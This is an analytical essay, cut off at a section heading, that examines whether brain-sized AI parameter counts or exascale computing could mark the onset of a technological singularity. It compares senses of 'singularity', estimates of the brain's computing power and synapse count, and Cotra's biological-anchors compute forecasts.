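# Can parameter counts mark the onset of the technological singularity?

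## What a parameter is and what the singularity is supposed to be

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological progress becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict. Writers have disputed for decades whether it will come and how to recognise its start. One proposal is that it begins when an artificial intelligence (AI) model reaches 100 trillion parameters, roughly the number of synapses in a human brain, or when a computer reaches exascale, a speed of a billion billion operations per second. A marker is an observable fact that people take as a sign that the singularity has begun or is about to begin.

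In 2026 several prominent people said that the singularity had already begun. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "We're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. He then published the lecture in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (2026). By November Kahn had written in *Welcome to the singularity* (2026) that Silicon Valley's leaders believe AI now drives change faster than humans can keep up. Testing such claims requires an agreed definition of "singularity". Testing the proposal about size also requires arithmetic, because parameters and exascale measure different things.

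### Parameters and tokens

Nearly all of today's leading AI models are neural networks, which turn input numbers into output numbers by passing them through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results along with a number of its own called the bias, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the network produces the outputs its designers want.

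Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia give the parameter count for a network small enough to check by hand. It has three inputs, a middle layer of four neurons, and two output neurons. Each middle neuron has one weight per input, which makes 12 weights, and each output neuron has one weight per middle neuron, which makes another 8. Each of the six neurons also has a bias, so the network has 20 weights and 6 biases, or 26 parameters.

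A language model works on the same principle with far more numbers. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* explains that a model with "7 billion parameters" has 7 billion adjustable numbers that together hold whatever it has learned about language and the world. In a typical mid-sized model, about 38% of the parameters are in the attention layers, which relate each token to the tokens around it. About half are in the feed-forward layers, which then process each token. Most of the rest are in the table that turns tokens into numbers.

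The 26-parameter network uses all its parameters every time it runs, which makes it a dense model. Many large models are instead mixture-of-experts models. Much of such a model consists of sub-networks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all those it stores, while its active parameters are those it uses to process one token. A model might store 100 trillion parameters and use only 5 trillion for any given token. A threshold of "100 trillion parameters" is therefore ambiguous unless its author specifies total or active parameters.

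### Operations, and operations per second

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or addition. FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine does per second. The abbreviations are easy to confuse, but they differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, so it is measured in FLOP. Exascale refers to a speed of at least 10^18 FLOP/s.

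Multiplying a machine's speed by its running time gives the total number of operations, so a machine running at exactly 10^18 FLOP/s performs 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP in a day. Some researchers report training compute in petaflop-days, which *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) defines as 10^15 operations per second times the 86,400 seconds in a day. Supercomputer rankings measure speed on 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses shorter numbers that chips can process faster. Public records of training compute, such as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

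A simple rule links a model's size to its training compute. When a network processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The 26-parameter network needs 20 multiplications and 20 additions to run once, leaving aside the fixed functions. So the forward pass costs about 2 operations per parameter per token. During training a backward pass follows, which works out from the error how each parameter should change. It costs about twice as much, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model for writing code, explains, because the computer must work out how the error depends on the weights and also how it depends on each layer's inputs. Two plus four makes six:

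training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For a dense model the active parameters are all the parameters, and the European Commission (2025) gives the formula in that form in its guidelines for companies that must work out whether EU rules on AI cover their models. For mixture-of-experts models researchers use the active number, as *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) does. The formula is an approximation that leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, put that work at typically under 10% of the total for the models it covered. The share rises with the length of the text, because the attention computation per token grows in proportion to that length, according to the formula in *CWM*. The omission matters little when the quantities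 being compared differ by factors of thousands.

The European Commission works through several small models, and two of them show that a model with fewer parameters can use more training compute. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other has 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens and used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 70% more.

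The same rule shows what a dense model at the proposed threshold would need. Suppose it has 10^14 parameters and trains on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for spending compute efficiently. That is 2 × 10^15 tokens, and

6 × 10^14 × 2 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP.

A machine running at 10^18 FLOP/s would take 1.2 × 10^12 seconds, or about 38,000 years, to train the giant model. The same machine could train the Commission's 3.8-billion-parameter model in 21 hours. Training the giant model in 100 days would require about 139,000 of these machines working at full speed, and real machines fall well short of that. In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that chips achieve half their theoretical peak, which would double either the time or the number of machines.

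An exascale machine with enough memory could in principle run a trained dense model of 10^14 parameters at 5,000 tokens a second, since a forward pass takes 2 × 10^14 operations per token. The same machine would be far too slow to train that model in the ordinary way. The training compute depends heavily on the model's design. If the 10^14 parameters belong to a mixture-of-experts model with 5 trillion active, and it trains on 20 tokens per active parameter, the compute falls to 3 × 10^27 FLOP and the time on that machine to about 95 years.

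The two proposed thresholds are a size and a speed, and reaching one doesn't imply reaching the other. Engineers could build an exascale machine while every model was still thousands of times smaller than 10^14 parameters. They could also build a network with 10^14 parameters but train it on so little data that it had almost no ability.

### Three senses of "singularity"

The word "singularity" has a similar problem. Yudkowsky (2007), a theorist of AI and its risks, sorted talk of the singularity into three schools and gave each a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

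The school of accelerating change holds that advances in technology help produce further advances, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong form adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which forecasters can use to predict when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky names the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate. This seems to be the oldest of the three senses of "singularity". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

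Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes that recollection but sets it aside because von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence. He argued that once minds greater than ours drive events, we reach "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky calls Vinge's view the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. Its core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future different in kind from the past, and its strong claim is that they will make it absolutely unpredictable. The argument for the strong claim is that predicting where the chess computer Deep Blue would move requires playing as well as Deep Blue, so predicting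 what any mind will do requires being at least as intelligent as it is.

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the British mathematician Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In the strong version that Yudkowsky describes, the process resembles a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off on average more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, one improvement would lead to ten in all and the process would die out, while at 1.1 each round would be a tenth larger than the one before.

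The core claims support one another, and many people hold all three, but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's computing trends smoothly to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both the view that nobody can predict anything beyond that point and the view that progress will then outpace the old trend. Writers often merge the senses anyway. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues note in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that later authors, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, called Good's intelligence explosion "the Singularity".

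The announcements of 2026 mix definitions in the same way. Clark describes a drastic increase in the pace of science and technology as a whole, which is closest to accelerating change, though he quotes Vinge in support. ABC News explains Altman's milestone as the point at which AI can improve itself, which is Good's idea. So two people who agree that the singularity has begun may mean different things by it.

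What a marker has to track depends on the sense of "singularity". Accelerating change suits numerical thresholds best, since forecasters in this school expect to use the curve to predict when they will be reached. But a smooth curve has no natural starting point, so someone would have to choose a milestone such as 10^14 parameters. In Vinge's sense, a marker has to track intelligence above the human level, at whatever size it appears. In Good's sense, it has to track when the feedback becomes strong enough to sustain itself, which need not involve faster computers. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes one type in which AI-driven improvements in software are enough on their own.

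### Four things "mark" could mean

Even once the meaning of "singularity" is settled, the claim that 100 trillion parameters mark its onset could mean that reaching this threshold defines the singularity, causes it, is necessary for it, or merely tends to accompany it. Different evidence would count against each reading.

Someone could define the singularity as beginning when a model reaches 10^14 parameters. The European Commission similarly considers a model "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text, although its guidelines call this test an indicative criterion. No observation can refute a definition, but evidence can show that it no longer matches what people cared about, as it would if a model crossed the line and progress stayed as slow and predictable as before. Yudkowsky made a related complaint about an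 older definition, which placed the singularity at the time when technology develops fastest. He asked what made that an interesting point in history apart from the definition.

A bolder, causal reading is that a model of that size would set off the singularity, presumably by being intelligent enough to do so. If the claim is that size is sufficient, one model above the threshold with no singularity after it would refute the claim, provided that its defenders have said how long the effect may take. Such a case would not refute the weaker claim that size contributes alongside good data and good algorithms. Refuting that claim would take comparisons between models that differ in little besides size, with the larger ones turning out no more capable. Vinge thought the trigger would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and did not expect it to look like a milestone. He imagined them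 protesting that "We were just tweaking some parameters", meaning adjusting them and not adding more.

The threshold could instead be a necessary condition, one without which the singularity cannot happen. Vinge held a similar view about hardware. He called it probably foolish to expect human-level AI before computers matched the power of the brain, and he expected the software to take so long that success would come only after hardware had gone well beyond that. On this view, a huge model that changes nothing is not counterevidence, but the view would be refuted if superhuman intelligence or runaway self-improvement arrived while every model was still below the threshold. Good already doubted that a computer would need to match the brain. Neurons are unreliable and the brain depends on redundancy, so it may perform far more operations per second than a computer made of reliable parts would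 need. Vinge's own list of routes to the singularity also includes biological improvement of the human intellect, which would require no large AI model. Even if the threshold is necessary, knowing when it is met may be of little help in dating the singularity, just as electricity is necessary for AI but was in use long before anyone built a computer.

The most modest reading is that the threshold only tends to accompany the singularity, as a falling barometer tends to precede a storm without causing it. EU law uses a higher compute threshold in roughly this way. Regulators presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, as Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline* (2025) explains, and the European Commission's guidelines let a company contest the classification. A single exception does not refute a tendency;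 that takes repeated cases in which the sign or the event occurs without the other. Since the singularity can happen at most once, the evidence has to come from things that happen repeatedly. If models of similar size differ widely in ability, or if ability keeps rising while parameter counts stand still, there is little reason to expect the count to signal the singularity.

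## The view that a model as large as the brain marks the onset

In March 2022 Simon Knowles, a co-founder of the British chip company Graphcore, argued for a brain-size threshold. The human brain has hundreds of trillions of synapses, the junctions between neurons that pass signals, while the largest neural networks of the time had about a trillion parameters. According to AIwire's *Graphcore Announces Wafer-on-Wafer IPU, ‘Good’ Computer* (2022), Knowles concluded that networks would have to grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold before a machine could clearly hold more information than the brain, and he said that this step "potentially unlocks ultra-intelligent AI".

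Graphcore planned to deliver such a machine by 2024. In *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer*, Toon and Knowles (2022) promised a computer that would support models of 500 trillion parameters, run at over 10^19 operations per second and cost about $120 million. They named it the Good computer, after I. J. Good, the mathematician who described the ultraintelligent machine in 1965.

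The view is appealing because the brain is the one system that everybody accepts as generally intelligent, and anatomists can estimate how many connections it has. The comparison therefore gives a number in advance, without any theory of how intelligence works. Knowles mainly compared sizes, but older versions of the argument compared speeds.

### Estimates of the brain's speed

The roboticist Moravec, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He reasoned that the retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina,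 and Moravec multiplied by that ratio to get 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

Moravec checked the figure against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For chess alone, Deep Blue was equivalent to a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. The check is weak, though, because no independent evidence supports that fraction. The estimate also depends on the method of scaling up from the retina. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier attempt that scaled by the number of neurons and gave 10^13 operations per second, a tenth of the later estimate.

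Moravec's 1998 paper also compares the sizes of brains and computers. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds about 10^14 bytes. That would be about one byte for each of the 10^14 instructions per second that Moravec estimated would match the brain, the same ratio that computer buyers had long tended to want. Moravec took this agreement as support for both estimates and predicted that cheap machines of this power would appear in the 2020s.

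Kurzweil arrived at higher speeds. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), puts the cost of reproducing what every region of the brain does at about 10^16 calculations per second. Simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of each neuron and connection would take about 10^19:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 10^2 transactions per second × 10^3 calculations per transaction = 10^19.

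The first two factors multiply to 10^14 connections, the same number as the proposed threshold for a model's size.

Exascale, at 10^18 operations per second, is 10,000 times Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, 100 times Kurzweil's lower figure and a tenth of his higher one, so it is hard to call it a brain-sized speed. Neither of them derives the exascale figure from the brain. It seems to come from computer engineering, where each thousandfold increase in speed has its own prefix, and it happens to fall within the range of brain estimates. In a notice for a talk by Knowles, Graphcore nonetheless linked exascale AI computing to the "meaningful milestone" of models with more parameters than the brain.

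### From speed to size

By 2021 chip companies were stating the comparison in parameters. In August of that year the Californian company Cerebras (2021) announced "the world's first brain-scale AI solution". It put the brain at about 100 trillion synapses and the largest existing AI clusters at around 1% of that, or "1 trillion synapse equivalents, called parameters". Its new system could support models of 120 trillion parameters, which it kept in a separate 2.4-petabyte memory and streamed onto a very large chip one layer at a time.

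The 120 trillion figure was therefore a limit on storage, and Cerebras announced no trained model of that size. Training a dense model of about that size would occupy one exascale machine for tens of thousands of years. Chinese researchers aimed for a similar size with BaGuaLu, a system for training models on a supercomputer.

Enthusiasts claimed more for the Cerebras system than the company had in its announcement. Future Timeline's *World's first brain-scale AI solution* (2021) described the system as "more than the raw computational equivalent of a full human brain", which confuses how much a machine can store with how fast it computes. The following March, Future Timeline (2022) compared the 500 trillion parameters in Graphcore's plans with the brain's synapses and credited Good with the idea "now known as the 'intelligence explosion' or technological singularity".

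A recent version comes from physicists and engineers who design hardware. In *Physical Foundation Models* (April 2026), Wright, Wang and colleagues proposed building each trained model into its own device. Manufacturers would fix the parameters in the material, for example in the fine structure of a block of glass, and light passing through the glass would do the computation. They think such devices might run models of 10^15 or perhaps even 10^18 parameters, a thousand or a million times as many as today's largest models have.

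They offer three reasons for wanting hardware on that scale. People tend to use new computing capacity once they have it, and the same techniques would make smaller models cheaper to run. The third reason is what they call the biology counting argument. They doubt that 10^12 parameters would be enough for human-level intelligence, because human brains have roughly 10^14 synapses and real neurons behave in far more complex ways than artificial ones. It may require 10^15 parameters, or perhaps 10^18 or 10^21.

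Wright and colleagues add that they "don't claim to know" whether future AI will need such large models. Their counting argument takes up one paragraph of a paper about hardware, so it is weak evidence about brains. They suggest that a model may need at least that many parameters, which would make size necessary. But Knowles suggested that exceeding the brain might unlock ultra-intelligence, which is closer to saying that size is enough.

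### The argument and the step to a singularity

Taken together, these statements suggest an argument with four premises:

1. The human brain shows that a network with about 100 trillion synapses can be generally intelligent.
2. The brain learns by changing its synapses, so their number measures how much it can learn.
3. A parameter is the machine equivalent of a synapse.
4. The human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, so people owe their greater intelligence mainly to size.

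If all four premises hold, a model with about 100 trillion parameters should be able to match human intelligence. Without the premise about primates, human intelligence might depend on some special feature of the human brain that an artificial network of the same size could lack. Even with that premise, the brain is evidence only about its size in combination with its wiring and many years of experience. It does not show that a smaller network would fail, or that 100 trillion parameters arranged differently would succeed.

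None of the premises mentions a singularity, and most people who make the comparison do not claim one. Moravec predicted machines with human-like performance. In 2021, Shapiro, who blogs as daveshap, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each to get 700 trillion parameters. He thought models might pass that size by 2030 and that human-level intelligence would then mostly affect jobs and the economy. Wright and colleagues discuss what human-level intelligence may require, and Cerebras promised only new research on brain-sized models. But an article that Graphcore republished says the company wants its machine to be the one Good described, or at least a big step towards it.

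Good's intelligence explosion could link a brain-sized model to the singularity, but it starts only with a machine that designs machines better than people do. A model that only equals a human brain does not meet that condition, and one more human-level mind among billions would hardly change the pace of research. Moravec made a similar economic point about the supercomputers of 1998, asking why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to create one artificial human when millions of real ones were available for much less.

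Defenders can answer that human-level machines would have advantages that people lack. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports that Kurzweil names accuracy and the ability to work constantly at peak capacity, but objects that a machine with some advantages need not be better overall. Copying is probably a stronger reason. Moravec pointed out that engineers train a program once and every copy then starts fully educated, so one human-level model could quickly become a workforce. The size of that workforce depends on the available hardware. A dense model with twice as many parameters needs about twice as much computation for every token, so the same chips could run only about half as many copies at the same speed, which offsets some of the benefit of the extra parameters.

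Kurzweil predicts a singularity in about 2045, but he places it far beyond the point at which machines match the brain. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, by the early 2030s the world will each year produce new computing capacity equal to that of all living human brains, about 10^26 calculations per second. He says this will not yet be a singularity because it will not expand our intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, so spending $10^12 a year will add 10^35 calculations per second. That is a billion times the capacity of all human brains today and equal to the capacity of 10^17 exascale machines.

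AI Impacts finds it unclear why the disruption should come only at a factor of a billion, and the choice does look arbitrary. Still, Kurzweil doesn't support treating a single brain-sized model or exascale machine as the onset. He also called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from studying the brain. In The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), he said the controversy had already moved from hardware to algorithms.

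### Synapses and parameters

The idea that the number of synapses measures how much a brain can learn has some support. Moravec notes that the human genome contains only a few billion bits. At one byte each, 100 trillion synapses would hold more than 100,000 times as much, so genes cannot set them one by one, and experience presumably sets many of them. Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, recount how the psychologist Karl Lashley removed parts of rats' cortex, the outer layer of the brain, and found that learned behaviour got worse in proportion to the amount removed, wherever he took it from. One would expect that result if the capacity to learn depended on the quantity of tissue, at least within a single species.

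The assumption that one synapse equals one parameter has much less support. Knowles called synapses "very similar to the parameters" of an artificial network, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *AI computer maker Graphcore unveils 3D chip, promises 500-trillion-parameter ‘ultra-intelligence’ machine*. Shapiro made the same assumption but called it a big "if" and said he had no idea how many parameters equal a synapse.

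In a 2015 blog post, the AI researcher Dettmers argued that equating parameters with synapses leaves out most of what neurons do. Dendrites, the branches that receive a neuron's inputs, process signals themselves, and neurons can learn without firing. He concluded that a single neuron resembles a small image-recognition network with two layers. If so, one parameter per synapse is far too few. Dettmers thought a singularity was unlikely this century.

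Moravec had already answered an objection of this kind. His estimate allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which he admits is probably too few to simulate a cell that can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in that time. But a computer can do the neurons' job without simulating them. An efficient program could reproduce the combined work of a thousand neurons, much as robot-vision programs reproduced the retina's edge detection. This is a good reply, but it also weakens the case for a threshold of 100 trillion parameters, because if programs can skip the inner workings of neurons, they may be able to skip many of the synapses too.

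The synapse count is itself uncertain. Most of these writers use 10^14, and Shapiro's figure is seven times higher. Dettmers gives a total of 10^13 for the adult brain, but his averages imply about 1.8 × 10^15, some 180 times as many. He puts about three quarters of the brain's 86 billion neurons in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, with 25,000 synapses each, and the rest in the cerebrum, with 5,000 to 15,000 each. At least one of Dettmers's figures must be badly wrong.

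Language models offer a more direct comparison with the brain. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, estimated in 2023 that the technology behind ChatGPT had between 500 billion and a trillion connections. Yet he said that OpenAI's GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any single person (Fortune, 2023). He told the journalist Scott Pelley that this suggests a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections" (interview excerpted in Digital Scholarship).

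Hinton gave a fuller explanation in February 2026 on the programme *StarTalk*, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. A person has about 100 trillion connections but lives for only two or three billion seconds. A life of two billion seconds gives 50,000 connections for each second of experience. Large models have about 1% as many connections and thousands of times more experience. The European Commission's 600-million-parameter example had 60,000 training tokens for each parameter. A token is not a second, but the balance between connections and experience is clearly reversed. A brain has to learn as much as possible from each experience, while a model has to fit a huge amount of experience into few connections. Hinton thinks backpropagation, the method used in the backward pass of training, is very good at this. In the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial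 Lecture*, he adds that identical copies of a network can study different data and share what they learn by averaging their weights.

If Hinton is right, the brain may have so many synapses because it has so little data, and a machine with plenty of data would not need as many. His comparison counts against the claim that human-level AI needs 100 trillion parameters. But it is weaker evidence about intelligence than about knowledge, since an encyclopedia also contains more facts than any of its readers know. It also doesn't show that a model with 100 trillion parameters would be unremarkable. When a *StarTalk* host asked whether adding connections would easily let models surpass people, Hinton replied that for several years larger networks with more data had improved very predictably, and that it was an open question whether the gains were petering out.

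### Larger brains and different brains

The premise about primates rests on neuron counts. For the figure of 16 billion neurons in the human cerebral cortex, Werbos and Wack cite a 2009 paper by Azevedo and colleagues, whose title describes the human brain as "an isometrically scaled-up primate brain". This means it has the proportions expected of a primate brain that large. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, which compares 14 primate species, partly supports this. The major components of the brains followed regular patterns across a 350-fold range in size. But the larger brains were less connected overall, with sparser long-range connections in particular, so they were not simply scaled-up copies of the smaller ones.

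Whales and elephants are a more obvious problem. Werbos and Wack report about 37 billion neurons in the pilot whale's neocortex, more than twice the human number. Elephant brains have about three times as many neurons as human brains, though most are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. If neuron counts alone determined general intelligence, we should expect pilot whales to be more intelligent than people.

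A defender can reply that the premise applies only to primates. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification*, found that rodent and primate brains grow by different rules. With a similar number of cortical neurons, primates have less white matter, the tissue that carries long-distance connections, and a smaller share of their neurons connect through it. A neuron count therefore means something different in each group. This answers the point about whales but weakens the comparison with machines. If size is a fair measure only among brains of a common design, it is a poor guide to an artificial network, whose design differs from a human brain's far more than a whale's does.

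Werbos and Wack argue that intelligence depends on architecture. They sort vertebrate brains into four levels and claim that no lineage reached a higher level by adding more of what it already had. Rodents learn only from their own experience. Primates can also learn by watching others, which the article attributes to mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another do the same. The human level involves a change in the cells themselves. In nine of ten mammalian species measured, larger neurons have more ion channels, the pores that carry electrical current, in their membranes. Humans are the exception. Their neurons use less energy, and Werbos and Wack suggest that the brain uses the saved energy for long-range connections. They put whales and dolphins at the top because their cortex lacks the layer that receives most sensory input in land mammals and has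 a different structure in its place.

The article's strongest evidence on the question of size is the ion-channel result, which suggests that human brains differ from those of other primates in more than quantity. But the step from cell chemistry to intelligence is an interpretation, and the level assigned to whales is the least secure. Werbos and Wack acknowledge that nobody has recorded activity in a whale's or dolphin's brain during complex behaviour. They also say that they are ranking architectures, not cognition. The article gives good reason to doubt that size explains everything, but size could still explain much of the difference.

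They also make a point that may count more strongly against the threshold. IQ scores rose by about 30 points over the twentieth century even though the human brain did not change biologically. They treat skills such as writing and arithmetic as a cultural layer on top of the brain, and say that training data likewise matters more than architecture alone in language models. If culture and schooling can raise measured ability that much in brains with the same number of synapses, a parameter count leaves out something important about what a network can do.

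### How far the threshold moves

These disagreements lead to very different thresholds. The table below shows how long the largest models would take to reach each threshold if they doubled in size every year, starting from 10^12 parameters, Wright and colleagues' approximate figure for the largest models today. The three thresholds from Wright and colleagues amount to 10, 10,000 and 10 million parameters per synapse, given 10^14 synapses.

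| Assumption | Threshold in parameters | Years of doubling from 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter does the work of 100 synapses | 10^12 | 0 |
| 10 trillion synapses, one parameter each | 10^13 | 3 |
| 100 trillion synapses, one parameter each | 10^14 | 7 |
| Only the cortex counts: 16 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each | 1.1 × 10^14 | 7 |
| The whole brain counts: 100 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each | 7 × 10^14 | 9 |
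| 100 trillion synapses, 10 parameters each | 10^15 | 10 |
| Dettmers's averages for each brain region, one parameter per synapse | 1.8 × 10^15 | 11 |
| 100 trillion synapses, 10,000 parameters each | 10^18 | 20 |
| 100 trillion synapses, 10 million parameters each | 10^21 | 30 |

In 2021, Shapiro made the deliberately modest assumption that parameter counts would double every year. That rate implied models of 51 trillion parameters by 2026, about fifty times the size that Wright and colleagues report, so the real waits could be much longer.

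The threshold varies by a factor of about 180 with the estimated number of synapses, but by a factor of a billion with the number of parameters assumed to equal a synapse. Counting synapses more carefully won't narrow the second range. The first row assumes that Hinton's comparison extends from knowledge to ability in general, in which case models had roughly reached the threshold by 2023. On the last row's assumption, they would still have 30 doublings to go. Forecasters face a similar problem with biological anchors, which use the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level model.

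## The view that training compute is the better measure of scale

A parameter count gives the size of a network but not how much training it has had. Training compute, the number of operations used in training, depends on both. Many forecasters therefore use it to measure scale, though they agree with Knowles that growing scale is a sign of what is coming. They also want to correct the total for better algorithms. A better algorithm lets a later model reach the same ability with fewer operations, so the raw total understates progress.

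### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to estimate how much training compute would be enough came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train "transformative" AI, roughly AI that could raise the world's economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. This economic milestone need not be a singularity, though such fast growth would come close to one in the accelerating-change sense.

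Cotra based her estimates on six biological quantities, or anchors, and assumed the algorithms of 2020 for all six. For three of the anchors, she assumed a neural network that works at about the speed of a brain, and multiplied the operations it performs per second by the seconds of experience it needs.

She estimated that the brain runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s. According to an earlier study for Open Philanthropy, that speed is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. She guessed that a system designed by humans would need about ten times as much computation, or 10^16 operations for each second of experience at a human pace.

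She then converted this speed into a parameter count. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter per run, and she expected a model working at human pace to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. This gives 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, so the model could have from 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Her central figure was 3 × 10^14, three times the brain-size threshold and within her range for the number of synapses in the brain.

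The length of training depends on how many data points the model needs and how much experience goes into each. Cotra estimated the number of data points from the behaviour of existing models. It rises with the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about six times as many (a later rule, from DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla, increases the data in step with the size). She called the experience behind each data point the effective horizon length. A model learning to answer customers' phone calls can get feedback within seconds or minutes. A model that has to become good at learning new skills over several months may need months of experience for every data point. The formula is

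training compute = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points.

For short horizons, with a median of 32 seconds, she arrived at a median of 10^31 FLOP. This corresponds to about 3 × 10^13 data points:

10^16 × 32 × 3 × 10^13 ≈ 10^31.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives almost the same answer for a dense model with 3 × 10^14 parameters. Such a model would train on 6 × 10^15 tokens, and 6 × 3 × 10^14 × 6 × 10^15 is about 1.1 × 10^31. But the median rises to 3 × 10^34 with horizons of about nine hours, and to 10^38 with horizons of about a year. Cotra said the horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty.

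The lifetime anchor, one of the other three, assumes that training a machine takes about as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because existing models needed far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, trained on 300 billion tokens, about a hundred lifetimes of reading. She then assigned less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, because if those amounts were enough, a company would presumably have trained such a valuable model already. This raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

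The genome anchor assumes a model that computes as fast as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, and researchers might manage something similar. Cotra was sceptical because she estimated that a version for a mouse-sized brain would have cost only about $2.25 million to train, yet nobody had produced a model that could learn complicated games within minutes.

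The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed that 10^21 were alive at a time, each performing 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, adjusted upward | 10^28 | 5% |
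| Short horizon | Brain-speed network, about 32 seconds per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 750 million parameters, about 5 years per data point | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-speed network, about 9 hours per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-speed network, about a year per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
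| None of these | More compute than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

*Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that these weights, combined with projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The table counts against using parameter counts. The three network anchors all assume the same distribution of model sizes, centred on 3 × 10^14 parameters, but their median estimates of training compute differ by up to a factor of ten million. The genome anchor assumes a model 400,000 times smaller than the short-horizon anchor does, yet requires 300 times as much compute. If these estimates are even roughly right, knowing that a model has as many parameters as a brain has synapses tells us little about whether it has had enough training. The case for compute is not very strong either,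 because the estimates span 17 orders of magnitude, from 10^24 for the raw lifetime figure to 10^41 for the evolution figure.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the reply

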